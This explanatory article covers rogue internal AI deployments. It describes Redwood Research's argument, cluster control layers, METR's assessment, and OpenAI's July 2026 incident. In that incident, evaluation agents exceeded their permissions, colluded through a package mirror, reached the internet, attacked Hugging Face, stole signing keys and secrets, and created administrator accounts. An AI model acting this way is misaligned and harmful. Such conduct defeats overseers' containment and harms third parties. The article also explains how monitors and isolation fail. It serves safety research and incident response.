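# Rogue internal deployment: how an AI company could retake its own compute cluster

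## What is a rogue internal deployment, and which parts of a cluster does it involve?

A rogue internal deployment is an AI model running inside its developer's infrastructure without the safety measures that should cover every use of it. A deployment here is any running use of a model, from a public chatbot with millions of customers to one engineer's experiment on a single machine. It is "rogue" if it lacks those safeguards, whatever the motive. A model could end up running this way because it secretly planned to, because it took a reckless shortcut on an ordinary task, or because a person set it up.

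Rogue internal deployment is possible because AI companies give their own models a lot of access. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it, and lists permissions that outside customers never get: reading private code, writing experimental code, launching training runs and connecting to other internal AI systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that internal agents may have access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Companies also use their newest models internally first. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. A model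 doing AI research under these conditions works on, or right next to, the machines that store and run it.

### The definition and its variants

The term "rogue deployment" comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay that Buck Shlegeris published in June 2024. Redwood studies AI control, meaning ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. In the essay, safety measures are interventions that a developer applies to all deployments of a model, including those for its own staff. Examples include a weaker, trusted model that checks the stronger model's work, and security that makes the weights hard to steal. A rogue deployment is one without these measures.

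The essay uses the concept to sort catastrophes. In some, the safety measures run the whole time but fail to catch the harm. In others, something goes wrong while the measures are in place, and an unguarded deployment starts and later causes the catastrophe. The essay treats the rogue deployment as an intermediate event that is bad because of what it makes possible. A company could take its machines back in the time between the start of the deployment and the eventual harm.

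People often leave the prevention of rogue deployments to the security team. Shlegeris thinks safety researchers should treat it as their problem too, because models that do engineering inside the company will probably need permissions that they could use to start a rogue deployment.

A rogue deployment is internal if the model runs in the developer's own data centre, and external if someone, or the model itself, copies the weights to hardware that the developer does not control. Whoever runs an external copy can strip out the safety training. An external copy needs a server and some way to pay for it or steal it. An internal deployment has chips and electricity from the start, but it has to go unnoticed by the developer, who knows where the data centre is and can switch it off as a last resort.

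A model could start a rogue internal deployment while working as a research agent. An employee could start one for private gain, out of fanaticism, or by skipping safety steps through laziness or incompetence. Senior leaders could do it to get the model's help in a power struggle. An outside hacker who breaks in but can't get the weights out could run the model remotely on the company's cluster, which gives them most of the benefit of stealing it. These culprits could also work together, especially spies and hackers. The discussion below assumes the model is the culprit, but the mechanisms are much the same in every case.

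Other organisations have narrowed the definition. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026) describes a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which the model launches an instance of itself with reduced safeguards, and that instance operates unmonitored on company systems for a sustained period. It can be a complete instance with its own accelerator chips (the processors that run AI models) or a client program that queries the company's existing model service with special privileges. Anthropic groups cases that last less than a few days with targeted sabotage of safety research instead. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes an AI making rogue copies of itself on company servers. That wording leaves out privileged clients, which don't require a copy of the model, and rogue deployments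 started by people.

The most important difference between the definitions is whether they set a minimum duration. A company worried about months of covert work can reasonably exclude short episodes, but Redwood's broader definition, which has no minimum, suits the question of recovery better because an hour may be long enough for an unguarded model to prepare a longer rogue deployment.

In its February 2026 risk report covering Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic counted the model's likely lack of inclination to launch a rogue internal deployment as a moderate mitigating factor. Two months later, it called the same factor weak for Mythos Preview and added that a model might plausibly launch one just to get around a permission or a rate limit. It still judged the overall risk of significant harm from Mythos Preview's misaligned actions to be very low, though higher than for earlier models.

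To apply any of these definitions, someone has to know which uses the safety measures cover, and outsiders generally don't. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor, so some authorised agents may be running unmonitored. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, lists among its subjects an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Taken literally, Redwood's definition covers such a gap whether or not anyone intended it. Staff can deal with an authorised job that lacks a monitor much more easily than with a job nobody knows about.

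### One task, three servers

An agent normally depends on at least three computers, which do different jobs and deserve different levels of trust. People often talk about the machine that an agent "is running on", but this is misleading, as Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, also by Shlegeris, shows.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out whether a change to a training script makes a small model learn faster. The request goes to the scaffold server, which runs the agent scaffold, the program that repeatedly queries a model and carries out the actions it chooses. The scaffold starts a new agent instance and combines the employee's request, some standing instructions, and perhaps a few relevant documents into a text for the model to work from.

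The scaffold then sends that text to the inference server, which holds the weights and runs the model on specialised chips, usually GPUs (graphics processors). Many services within the company share this server. The model outputs a structured reply that proposes an action, such as editing a file, running a command, asking the employee a question or declaring the task finished.

When the reply arrives, the scaffold has not yet carried out the proposed action, which is why the essay calls this the natural place for a safety check. The scaffold can ask a weaker, trusted model whether the action is acceptably safe. Depending on the answer, the scaffold carries out the action, flags it for human review, or discards it and gets another.

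If the action is to run code, the scaffold sends the code to the execution server, where it runs in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code can access. The server returns the results to the scaffold, which adds them to the text and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model marks the task complete or cannot make further progress.

In this design, the model never directly interacts with the program that runs its loop or the program that runs the model. It ordinarily affects them by writing changes to their code, which the company then deploys to those servers. Shlegeris gives the example of a Claude agent on his laptop. The laptop executes the agent's commands, but the weights are in Anthropic's data centre, and code on the laptop can reach them no more easily than an outside hacker could.

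In practice, small projects often put the scaffold and the execution environment on one computer. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, did this with its "AI Scientist" agent, a choice Shlegeris calls bizarre. The agent edited its own code to give itself a longer time limit. On other occasions it started too many processes, and used up so much disk space that it crashed the machine.

A more serious exception is research that needs the weights themselves on the execution server, and he expects there will be some. A company can put whatever monitoring it likes on a shared inference service because it controls the code there. But by default, an employee or agent with the weights on their own machine can do whatever they like with them.

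The architecture also shows where a rogue internal deployment could run. If the execution server has both the weights and GPUs, an unauthorised agent could run entirely on that machine, with none of the company's checks in its loop. Anthropic calls this a complete instance. If the execution server only has permission to query the inference server, an unauthorised scaffold could run on the execution server and send its queries to the inference server. This kind of deployment, the client, never touches the weights. Shlegeris thinks the client is easier to prevent, because basic monitoring on the inference server should catch queries that blatantly serve an unauthorised scaffold. The remaining possibility is that the inference or scaffold service itself has been subverted, in which case the company would be looking for evidence in a compromised service.

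### The layers underneath

The three servers are roles, and something has to assign them to physical machines. A cluster is a group of machines, often thousands, connected by a fast network, that staff manage as one system. Each machine is a node. To see the rest of the structure, suppose the agent from the example now needs eight GPUs for an hour to run its experiment.

Shlegeris expects companies to make AI agents queue for GPUs by submitting jobs to a scheduler such as Slurm, because idle GPUs become more costly as AI labour becomes cheaper. The scheduler is part of the control plane, the software that decides which jobs run on which machines and with which permissions. Kubernetes is the best-known example. Anyone with administrator rights over the control plane can start, change or stop any job in the cluster.

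Before accepting the job, the control plane uses an identity service to verify who submitted it. This service issues credentials to people, programs and agents and records what each is allowed to do. A separate secrets store holds the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to reach one another. Machines have no other way to verify who sent a valid credential, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident mentions cloud-hosted identity and secrets services, as well as a managed Kubernetes service, in which a cloud provider runs much of the control plane for its customer.

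The job then needs software. OpenAI set up its research environment so that agents' jobs would fetch packages from internal mirrors instead of public sites. One of these was Artifactory, a package manager from JFrog that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as a third-party service hosted internally. Some jobs could also read web pages through a central cache with its own rules. Mirrors reduce direct contact with the internet and make installation more reliable, but they also connect otherwise unrelated jobs. So do code repositories and the release pipeline, which automatically tests new code and installs it on the servers.

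After the scheduler picks a node, that node's host operating system starts the job, usually in a container. A container packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from other programs, but it shares the host's operating system. A virtual machine isolates the program more strongly by giving it a simulated computer with its own operating system. An administrator of the host can read and alter its containers and any monitoring programs running on it. Much of a cluster's telemetry, the measurements of activity in its machines, networks and buildings, comes from this level.

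The network determines which machines can exchange data. OpenAI controlled the network boundary of its agents' containers separately from the containers themselves, so one could fail without the other failing. Anthropic says its general defences include limits and monitors on traffic to the internet and between clusters.

Two further layers lie outside the software that runs jobs. The first, out-of-band management, lets staff reach, restart or switch off a machine through a separate network and controller, without using its operating system. In most servers the controller is a small computer on the main circuit board that keeps working while the server is off. The layer below is the building, with its electrical feeds, breakers and cooling.

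The table shows the usual division of labour, though this varies between companies. A company that rents its machines leaves most of the work in the lower rows to its provider.

| Layer | What it controls | Who normally administers it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference and scaffold services | Access to the model, the agent loop, checks on proposed actions | The developer's engineering and research-platform teams |
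| Scheduler and control plane | Which jobs run on which machines, and with which permissions | The cluster or infrastructure team; partly the cloud provider if the service is managed |
| Identity service and secrets store | Who can log in, what each account may do, the keys programs use | The security or IT team, often for the whole company |
| Shared services (package mirrors, code repositories, release pipeline) | What software reaches the machines | Developer-tools and platform teams |
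| Host operating system | Everything that runs on one machine, including its local logs | The infrastructure team; the cloud provider for the layer beneath a rented virtual machine |
| Network | Which machines can exchange data, and with whom outside | Network engineers at the developer or the provider |
| Out-of-band management | Restart, power-off and reinstallation of individual machines | Hardware operations staff, at the provider if the machines are rented |
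| Building power and cooling | Whether anything runs at all | The data-centre operator, often a separate company |

Each layer in this table can usually override the layers above it. Whoever controls the host can override its containers, and whoever controls the power can override the host. The identity service complicates this order because staff often use the same company login for several layers. If the password for the out-of-band controllers is in the same secrets store as everything else, a breach of that store can compromise two layers that look independent on a diagram.

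### Three degrees of compromise

Redwood Research grades rogue deployments by how much compute they have. At the low end, a model runs an unauthorised scaffold on part of the 100 GPU-hours the company approved for a fine-tuning run (further training of an existing model). At the high end, the model has compromised the data centre so thoroughly that it uses most of the machines without anyone noticing.

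The amount of compute a rogue model uses indicates how much work it can do, but not how hard it would be to remove. A model with access to the company's identity service could be hard to remove even if it used very few chips. Which systems the staff still control is a better measure of how hard recovery would be, and by that measure there are three degrees of lost control.

In the mildest form of rogue internal deployment, the model runs an unauthorised job on machines that the company had already allotted to it. The scheduler, the identity service and the other nodes still work as intended, and staff who notice the job can end it with ordinary tools. They may not notice it quickly, because from outside it can look like the approved job it replaced. Shlegeris thinks that even ten GPUs for one hour could be enough for the model to take thousands of unrestricted actions in search of a longer-lasting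 foothold.

An intruder with administrator control of one cluster commands the control plane, so it can start jobs on any node, give them any permissions, stop monitoring jobs and read the secrets stored there. The company can no longer rely on the cluster's own reports of what it is running, but it still controls its other clusters and the building. OpenAI's agents reached this degree of control in July 2026, when they gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters and, with it, credentials for its secrets and identity services. Whether the intruder can move beyond one cluster depends on what such credentials give access to, and a company may need some time to find that out.

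The most serious degree is control of the systems that administer all clusters: the company-wide identity service, the central secrets store, the release pipeline, or the top-level account through which the company rents its machines. An intruder at this level could create accounts, lock staff out, and use the pipeline to restore whatever responders had just deleted. Staff could not assume that a message or approval from a colleague's account came from that colleague. They would have to respond using only what those systems do not control, which might be little more than the power supply if the company's systems are badly organized.

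## Why do researchers think it is easy to start but possible to reverse?

Shlegeris wrote his 2024 essay to point out that a model has to do a great deal of work to cause a catastrophe, but very little to get away from the safety measures that might catch it. By a catastrophe he means the final harm that a company can't accept even once, such as an AI amassing power or starting a war. He doesn't count a model's escape from its data centre, because that is only a step towards such harm.

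### The argument

In numbered form, Redwood Research's argument goes like this:

1. Causing a catastrophe takes a large number of actions, because gaining globally significant wealth, weapons or influence is work that people find very hard.
2. While the safety measures are running, each of those actions gives the company a chance to notice.
3. Starting a rogue deployment takes few actions. Shlegeris thinks that twenty lines of simple code might be enough for a model with access to its own weights.
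4. Once the rogue deployment is running, the safety measures no longer cover what the model does, so it can take the large number of actions unwatched.
5. A model that wants to cause a catastrophe will therefore quite likely try to start a rogue deployment first.

A monitor that rarely catches any single harmful action can still protect a company well against a long project, though not against a short one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each harmful action, independent of the others. If starting a rogue deployment takes ten harmful actions, the model has about a 90% chance of getting through all ten undetected. If causing a catastrophe takes a thousand, its chance is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

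Shlegeris's argument assumes a model that is not wildly more creative and intelligent than people, since a far more capable one might need only a few extraordinary actions to succeed. He also thinks the danger depends on what access models need for their work. If they do lots of research with direct access to the weights, he thinks it is probably a pretty big problem. If models have that access and plenty of compute, he doubts that a company could confidently rule out rogue internal deployments just by having a trusted model read the stronger model's work. He is unsure how much it would cost to monitor all internal use carefully enough.

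He would like companies to build their safety cases around this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use. In his version, the company shows that while the safety measures are in place, the model won't directly cause a catastrophe and no rogue deployment will start. A company that can't make a convincing argument for the second claim needs a way to end a rogue deployment that has already started.

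Shlegeris is more optimistic about ending a rogue internal deployment, because the company knows where the data centre is and can shut down or even destroy all of it. Redwood Research describes this as reliable though expensive. Theft of the weights can't be reversed that way, but it might be much easier to detect, since the weights have to leave the building and the company can limit how much data anyone uploads. Shlegeris is optimistic about simple measures like upload limits, which is mostly why he suspects rogue internal deployments may be the bigger problem.

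A complete shutdown works even if nobody can find the rogue deployment. Staff don't have to know which of several thousand machines it is running on or trust any logs. They only have to be suspicious enough to accept the disruption. If they want to keep the rest of the cluster running, they have to find the rogue deployment first, and knowing where the data center is doesn't help much with that. Even a complete shutdown can't recover weights that have already been copied elsewhere or undo harm that the model has already done.

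### What ten GPUs can do in an hour

The more compute a rogue deployment has, the more it can do before anyone responds. Shlegeris estimates that even with ten GPUs for one hour, it could take thousands of sequential actions.

He doesn't show a calculation, but a rough one is possible. It assumes that ten GPUs can run 100 agents at once, that each agent writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, and that an action takes 1,000 tokens, including the reasoning before it. It ignores the time it takes to read earlier text and execute commands. Each agent then writes 360,000 tokens in an hour, enough for 360 actions. The table varies these assumptions.

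| Rogue deployment | Tokens per action | Actions in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1,000 | 360 |
| One agent, with very short actions | 100 | 3,600 |
| 100 agents on ten GPUs | 1,000 | 36,000 |
| 100 agents on ten GPUs, at a tenth of the speed | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| 50,000 GPUs (more than half of a data centre with 90,000) | 1,000 | 180 million |

None of these inputs was measured, and any of them could be several times too high or too low. Still, "thousands" looks reasonable, and perhaps low, as a total for the small budget. It looks too high for a single agent working step by step, unless its actions are very short, and slow commands would reduce that agent's number of steps further. The difference matters because a hundred agents can look for weaknesses in a hundred places at once, but they can't speed up work in which each step depends on the result of the last.

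Ten GPUs for an hour is also small compared with ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents per day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000, about twice as much as in September. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, the 36 million tokens in the example would cost $900, which is less than half of the median researcher's daily use and about 4% of the use at the 90th percentile. A company that looked only for unusually heavy use would probably miss it.

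At the other end of Shlegeris's range, a model with most of a data centre would have enough compute for the long project itself. But it would be taking machines from jobs that staff are waiting for, so it could stay hidden only if it also controlled what they saw. Since a small deployment can lead to a larger one, the company's best chance to stop it easily may come while it is still small and hardest to notice.

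### Where a failed safeguard ends and a rogue deployment begins

Joe Collman, who commented on the essay, found it hard to draw the line between a safety measure that failed and one that was subverted. Suppose a model discovers a jailbreak, an input that makes another model ignore its instructions, and uses it to make the monitor approve everything from then on. Shlegeris classifies this as a failure without a rogue deployment. Collman thought one could reasonably call it a rogue deployment, because the safety measure is absent in the sense that matters. He wanted to distinguish whether a measure appears to be in effect, whether it is running as designed, and whether it provides the safety the company wanted from it.

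Shlegeris replied that he doesn't count a deployment as rogue when one measure fails unnoticed while the others keep working. He cares whether the model ended up running in a fundamentally different system architecture from the one the company designed. For example, the deployment is rogue if the model has set up another agent loop that bypasses the monitor, but not if the ordinary loop sends every action to the monitor and the monitor wrongly approves them.

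This distinction helps people trying to retake a cluster. If the architecture is different, staff have something to find and remove, such as an extra process, an unauthorised client or an altered service. They need to repair the monitor if it has been fooled, because there is nothing extra to remove.

But the distinction doesn't fully answer Collman. He found the reply clarifying but still thought the two cases had something important in common, because in both the model becomes much freer to take the many suspicious actions that a catastrophe requires. He also doubted that a company which had reliably prevented rogue deployments would then have good odds of catching everything else. Those odds are good if the monitor has an independent chance of catching each action, but much worse if the same flaw makes it miss all of them.

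The 1 in 23,000 chance in the earlier example came from treating a thousand checks as independent. Suppose instead there is a 5% chance that the model has a trick that fools the monitor every time. Its chance of completing the thousand actions is then at least 5%, more than a thousand times higher than before, and stays at least that high however many actions the project needs. So the claim that a catastrophe gives the company many chances to notice depends on how independent those chances are. This weakens the case for feeling safe when there is no rogue deployment, but it doesn't make a rogue deployment any harder to start.

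The essay's examples of employees who run a model without permission mostly involve bad motives or carelessness. Collman thought a central example should be an employee who believes the unauthorised deployment is good for the world and can make a convincing case to colleagues, and Shlegeris agreed. In that case, responders might have to deal with staff who want to keep the deployment running.

### Catastrophes that need no rogue deployment

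Shlegeris did not claim that preventing rogue deployments would prevent every catastrophe. Besides the jailbroken monitor, Redwood Research lists models that reason in a code that neither people nor monitors notice, and models whose work contains biases too subtle to spot in any single answer. For instance, a model might sabotage safety research so that the company wrongly believes its models are safe.

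He also gives two ways his picture could be wrong. A company might be unable to use its many chances to notice, for example because it has promised its users so much privacy that it can't see someone refining an attack over many attempts. Or a few actions might have an enormous effect. He hasn't seen a compelling argument for this, but the best candidate he has heard of is a model sabotaging the alignment of its successors, which might take only a few actions.

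A longer version of this objection appeared in the comments. Plenty of people have had bad intentions and none has ended the world, which suggests that causing a catastrophe from outside is hard, but this is weak evidence about what someone with a trusted job inside an AI company could do. A model in that position could corrupt the training of future models, or propose a flawed plan for aligning them and then defend it. If the company trusted the future models because of this corrupted work, they could do most of the work of causing a catastrophe, including the difficult parts, entirely within approved scaffolds. The first model would then have caused a catastrophe without a rogue deployment.

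Another commenter agreed that the concept would be more useful if every route without a rogue deployment were hard, but said that it is quite useful anyway and that the essay doesn't depend on that being true. Shlegeris later reviewed his own essay and wrote that the point still seemed very important to him and that people had underrated it when he published it. He thought rogue internal deployments were probably more important to think about than models copying themselves out when trying to reduce the risk from possibly misaligned agents inside a company.

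The objection refutes the view that retaking the cluster is enough. If a model corrupted its successor's training while doing authorised work, shutting down every unauthorised process would leave the corruption in place, and the company would also have to review the authorised work. But the objection is not a reason to think that a rogue deployment would be hard to start or that a company couldn't end one.

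### What METR found at four companies

Shlegeris was reasoning about models that didn't exist yet, but by early 2026 researchers could ask how far his argument applied to real ones. METR, an organisation that assesses AI models for catastrophic risks, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. The companies gave it access to those models and to non-public information, including how they used the models internally.

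According to METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. But they could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

METR defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Redwood's definition depends instead on whether the company's safety measures are missing. An employee who deliberately runs an unmonitored model has therefore started a rogue deployment only by Redwood's definition. Unauthorised agents whose every action still passes through the company's safety measures are a rogue deployment only by METR's. A model that secretly runs itself without a monitor meets both definitions.

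The agents' strengths and weaknesses help to explain the result. METR found that when progress was easy to check, as in finding software vulnerabilities or rewriting an existing program, agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Starting a small rogue deployment mostly requires engineering, but keeping it hidden while people search for it requires the skills at which the agents were weaker. METR also found that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality and could fail.

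METR's use of "motive" covered more than plans to take over. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. This suggests that a rogue deployment at one of these companies in early 2026 would more likely have begun as a shortcut than as the first step towards a catastrophe. An agent taking a shortcut would have had less reason to prepare for people trying to remove it.

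The conclusion that a company could reverse a rogue deployment applies only if someone is investigating it or has made shutting it down a high priority, so the company must already suspect something. The finding about hiding applies to deployments of significant scale, and ten GPUs for an hour may well fall below that. METR doesn't claim that a company would discover a deployment nobody was looking for.

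METR and Shlegeris also have different reasons for thinking that a company could reverse a rogue deployment. Shlegeris relies on the company's physical control of the building, which doesn't disappear when models improve, although using it is expensive. METR's conclusion depends on how capable the agents were in early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible over the following months. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

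METR thinks it can repeat this kind of company-wide assessment periodically, but two of its publications from November 2026 deal with other questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI speeds up research at one company. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and add that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. If stealth and strategic judgement are also getting harder to measure, it will be harder to tell when agents become able to withstand a shutdown.

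## What happened when agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster in July 2026?

OpenAI staff noticed their agents breaking out of bounds on three occasions before anyone stopped them. In the spring, METR had concluded that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating. OpenAI staff did investigate, and on 27 June they correctly worked out part of what was happening, but they let the agents continue.

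Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August 2026. On the same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which covers how the agents behaved but not how OpenAI responded.

### What the agents were doing

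OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests to see what the models could do without them.

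The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. One of the few other systems they could reach was Artifactory, the internal service they installed software packages from. They turned it into a message board and used it to get onto the internet.

Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

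About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server process to administrative or machine-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

The agents were mainly trying to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. They had derived the correct answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the effort had no effect on their scores.

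Agents also acted against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and did not contribute to it. This activity is the most relevant to retaking a cluster.

### What staff saw and what they decided

The table below follows OpenAI's technical report. All times in this section are in UTC.

| Date | What was visible | Who saw it | What they decided |
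|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | Scanning of the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems | A security monitoring tool, then on-call staff | The run did not have to stop |
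| 4 July | Artifactory stopped working under the volume of agent activity | Staff responsible for the service, after an alert on 5 July | To recover the service |
| 5–6 July | An unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Incident responders | To take Artifactory offline, rebuild it and revoke the agents' credentials; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
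| 8 July | Agents back on the internet, with a new message board | Nobody, on the published account | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of an intrusion | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | To ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Unusual identity-related activity associated with Artifactory's roles | The monitoring tool, then responders | To investigate, and later that day to start stopping the runs |
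| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company | Responders at both companies | To tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and to block ExploitGym entirely |

The alert on 27 June came within about a day of the agents' first administrator access to Artifactory. The responders who investigated it understood that agents were using the service to communicate and to reach other systems. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July were not aware that the message board existed or that the agents' communication was significant. At least two groups of staff had seen the board by then.

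OpenAI gives exact times for many events, so it is possible to work out the delays.

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Late-May observation (about 26 May) | First runs stopped, 19 July | About 54 days |
| Agents become Artifactory administrators, 26 June | Security incident opened, 5 July | Just under 9 days |
| Rebuilt Artifactory comes online, 6 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 46 hours 50 minutes |
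| Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | Alert, 19 July | 11 and a half days |
| First data extracted from a Hugging Face server, 11 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, 20 July | 9 days |
| Alert, 12:03 on 19 July | First runs stopped, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert, 12:03 on 19 July | Staff delete the administrator account that an agent created that afternoon, 00:55 on 20 July | 12 hours 52 minutes |

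The long delays came before the last alert and had different causes. From late May to early July, staff had relevant information but did not treat it as a containment failure. From 8 to 19 July, they apparently didn't know what was happening. A better monitor would have helped in the second period, but not necessarily in the first.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which did not cover these evaluations, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had made the monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so this was an easier test than a new incident would be. The page would also have helped only if whoever received it had stopped the run. On 27 June, the staff on call had an alert and a fairly accurate explanation of it, and they advised that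 there was no need to stop.

OpenAI partly accepts this. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in the summary published the same day that they "should" have. OpenAI has since changed its rules on who can stop a run.

### Why the first clean-up did not last

The responders on 5 July found unauthorised accounts and software in Artifactory, recognised that the agents had administrator control, and preserved the storage for investigation. About five and a half hours after opening the incident, they had a fresh installation running. By then they had also removed the shared Artifactory password from new jobs, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's developer.

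Rebuilding the service ended the outage, closed the known route to administrator access and, as a side effect, erased the message board. The fix seemed to work at first, and on 6 July the rebuilt service rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses.

But agents still needed Artifactory to install software, so they could still reach it, and it could still reach the internet. When the evaluation resumed, it still contained tasks that no model had solved, so agents had the same reasons as before to look for a way out. They got back onto the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest agent run in the dataset Wijk and colleagues examined began. By that afternoon they had a new message board, which worked differently from the one responders had erased.

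The model had also had practice during its training in May and June, when agents being trained were already using Artifactory to communicate and reach the internet. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of this improvised collaboration, which probably made the model more likely to think of an Artifactory message board during the evaluation.

Unlike a human hacker, who takes their skills with them when evicted, the intruder was OpenAI's own model, and its skills were stored in the model's weights. OpenAI started thousands of new copies of the model on 7 July, and a fresh installation of Artifactory could not remove those skills. To prevent another intrusion, the responders would have had to keep the model away from the service, change the tasks, or leave the evaluation off.

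They might well have done one of these things if they had known what the late-May team and the on-call staff knew. They had only seen the damage to Artifactory, so they treated the problem as a vulnerable package manager and fixed the vulnerability. If they had also known that agents in separate sandboxes were cooperating through Artifactory, the obvious conclusion would have been that the isolation between agents had failed.

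### The afternoon of 19 July

By 13 July, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory uses to sign its administrator credentials. Anyone with a copy could issue new credentials at will, without keeping a hidden program running.

On 19 July, agents again gained administrator access to Artifactory, this time in a separate evaluation run, by using such key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. The new agents were based on a different internal model, which was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, but had different later training. So even if OpenAI had shut down every agent that took part in the earlier theft, other agents could still have used the key material to gain access.

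The monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03. It is tempting to read this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it had lost a cluster, but in OpenAI's timeline, every dated step in the takeover of the cluster comes after the alert:

- By 14:43, agents had taken tokens from a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets.
- By 15:59, they controlled the operating system of a node in the cluster that hosted Artifactory.
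- By 16:35, they were starting jobs with privileged access to the machines underneath.
- At 16:48, an agent created a new Artifactory administrator account.
- From 16:50 to 17:00, agents replaced parts of the evaluation infrastructure with versions that they controlled.

Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, which OpenAI describes as shortly after it had investigated the alert. The investigation was quick compared with those of the previous two months, but five and a half hours is enough for one agent to take about 2,000 actions at the rough rate assumed earlier, 360 an hour. These agents read the 956 secrets in less than half that time.

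The secrets included master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the sensors, the programs that report each machine's activity to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Besides the tokens for the cloud secrets and identity services, agents obtained tokens for the research environment's release pipeline. They used these credentials to create public entry points in OpenAI's cloud, which may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to internet traffic.

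OpenAI does not explain what someone could do with the sensor credentials, which might have allowed only registering another machine or might have allowed sending false reports. OpenAI reports no tampering with the tool but doesn't describe checking for it. The alert came 2 hours and 40 minutes before the recorded theft, so the theft gives no reason to doubt the alert. After the theft, staff had less reason to trust the tool if it reported nothing unusual, at least until they had replaced the credentials or confirmed the result some other way.

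Hugging Face provided some of that confirmation the next day, none of which relied on OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI's responders sent it credentials they had found in the agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service and the same outside storage account.

### Containment

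OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and then blocked new ones. This cut off the agents in those runs, because their loops ran inside the evaluation, but it did not undo what they had built.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders ended six jobs that agents had created in the cluster, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also closed the routes agents had used to gain control of Artifactory and the cluster. At first they blocked all outbound network access from the research sandboxes, and later they removed Artifactory from that environment. They reinstalled the machines they knew the agents had compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, including its database and storage.

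Deleting the 22 accounts one at a time would have been a poor defence, because an agent with the signing key could have made another. OpenAI describes removing accounts, closing routes and rebuilding the systems around them. But rebuilding a machine doesn't invalidate secrets already copied from it, and OpenAI gives no date for replacing the 956 secrets.

By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work involving the family of internal research models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model involved in the incident and of models derived from it. It moved the family's checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model's weights, into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

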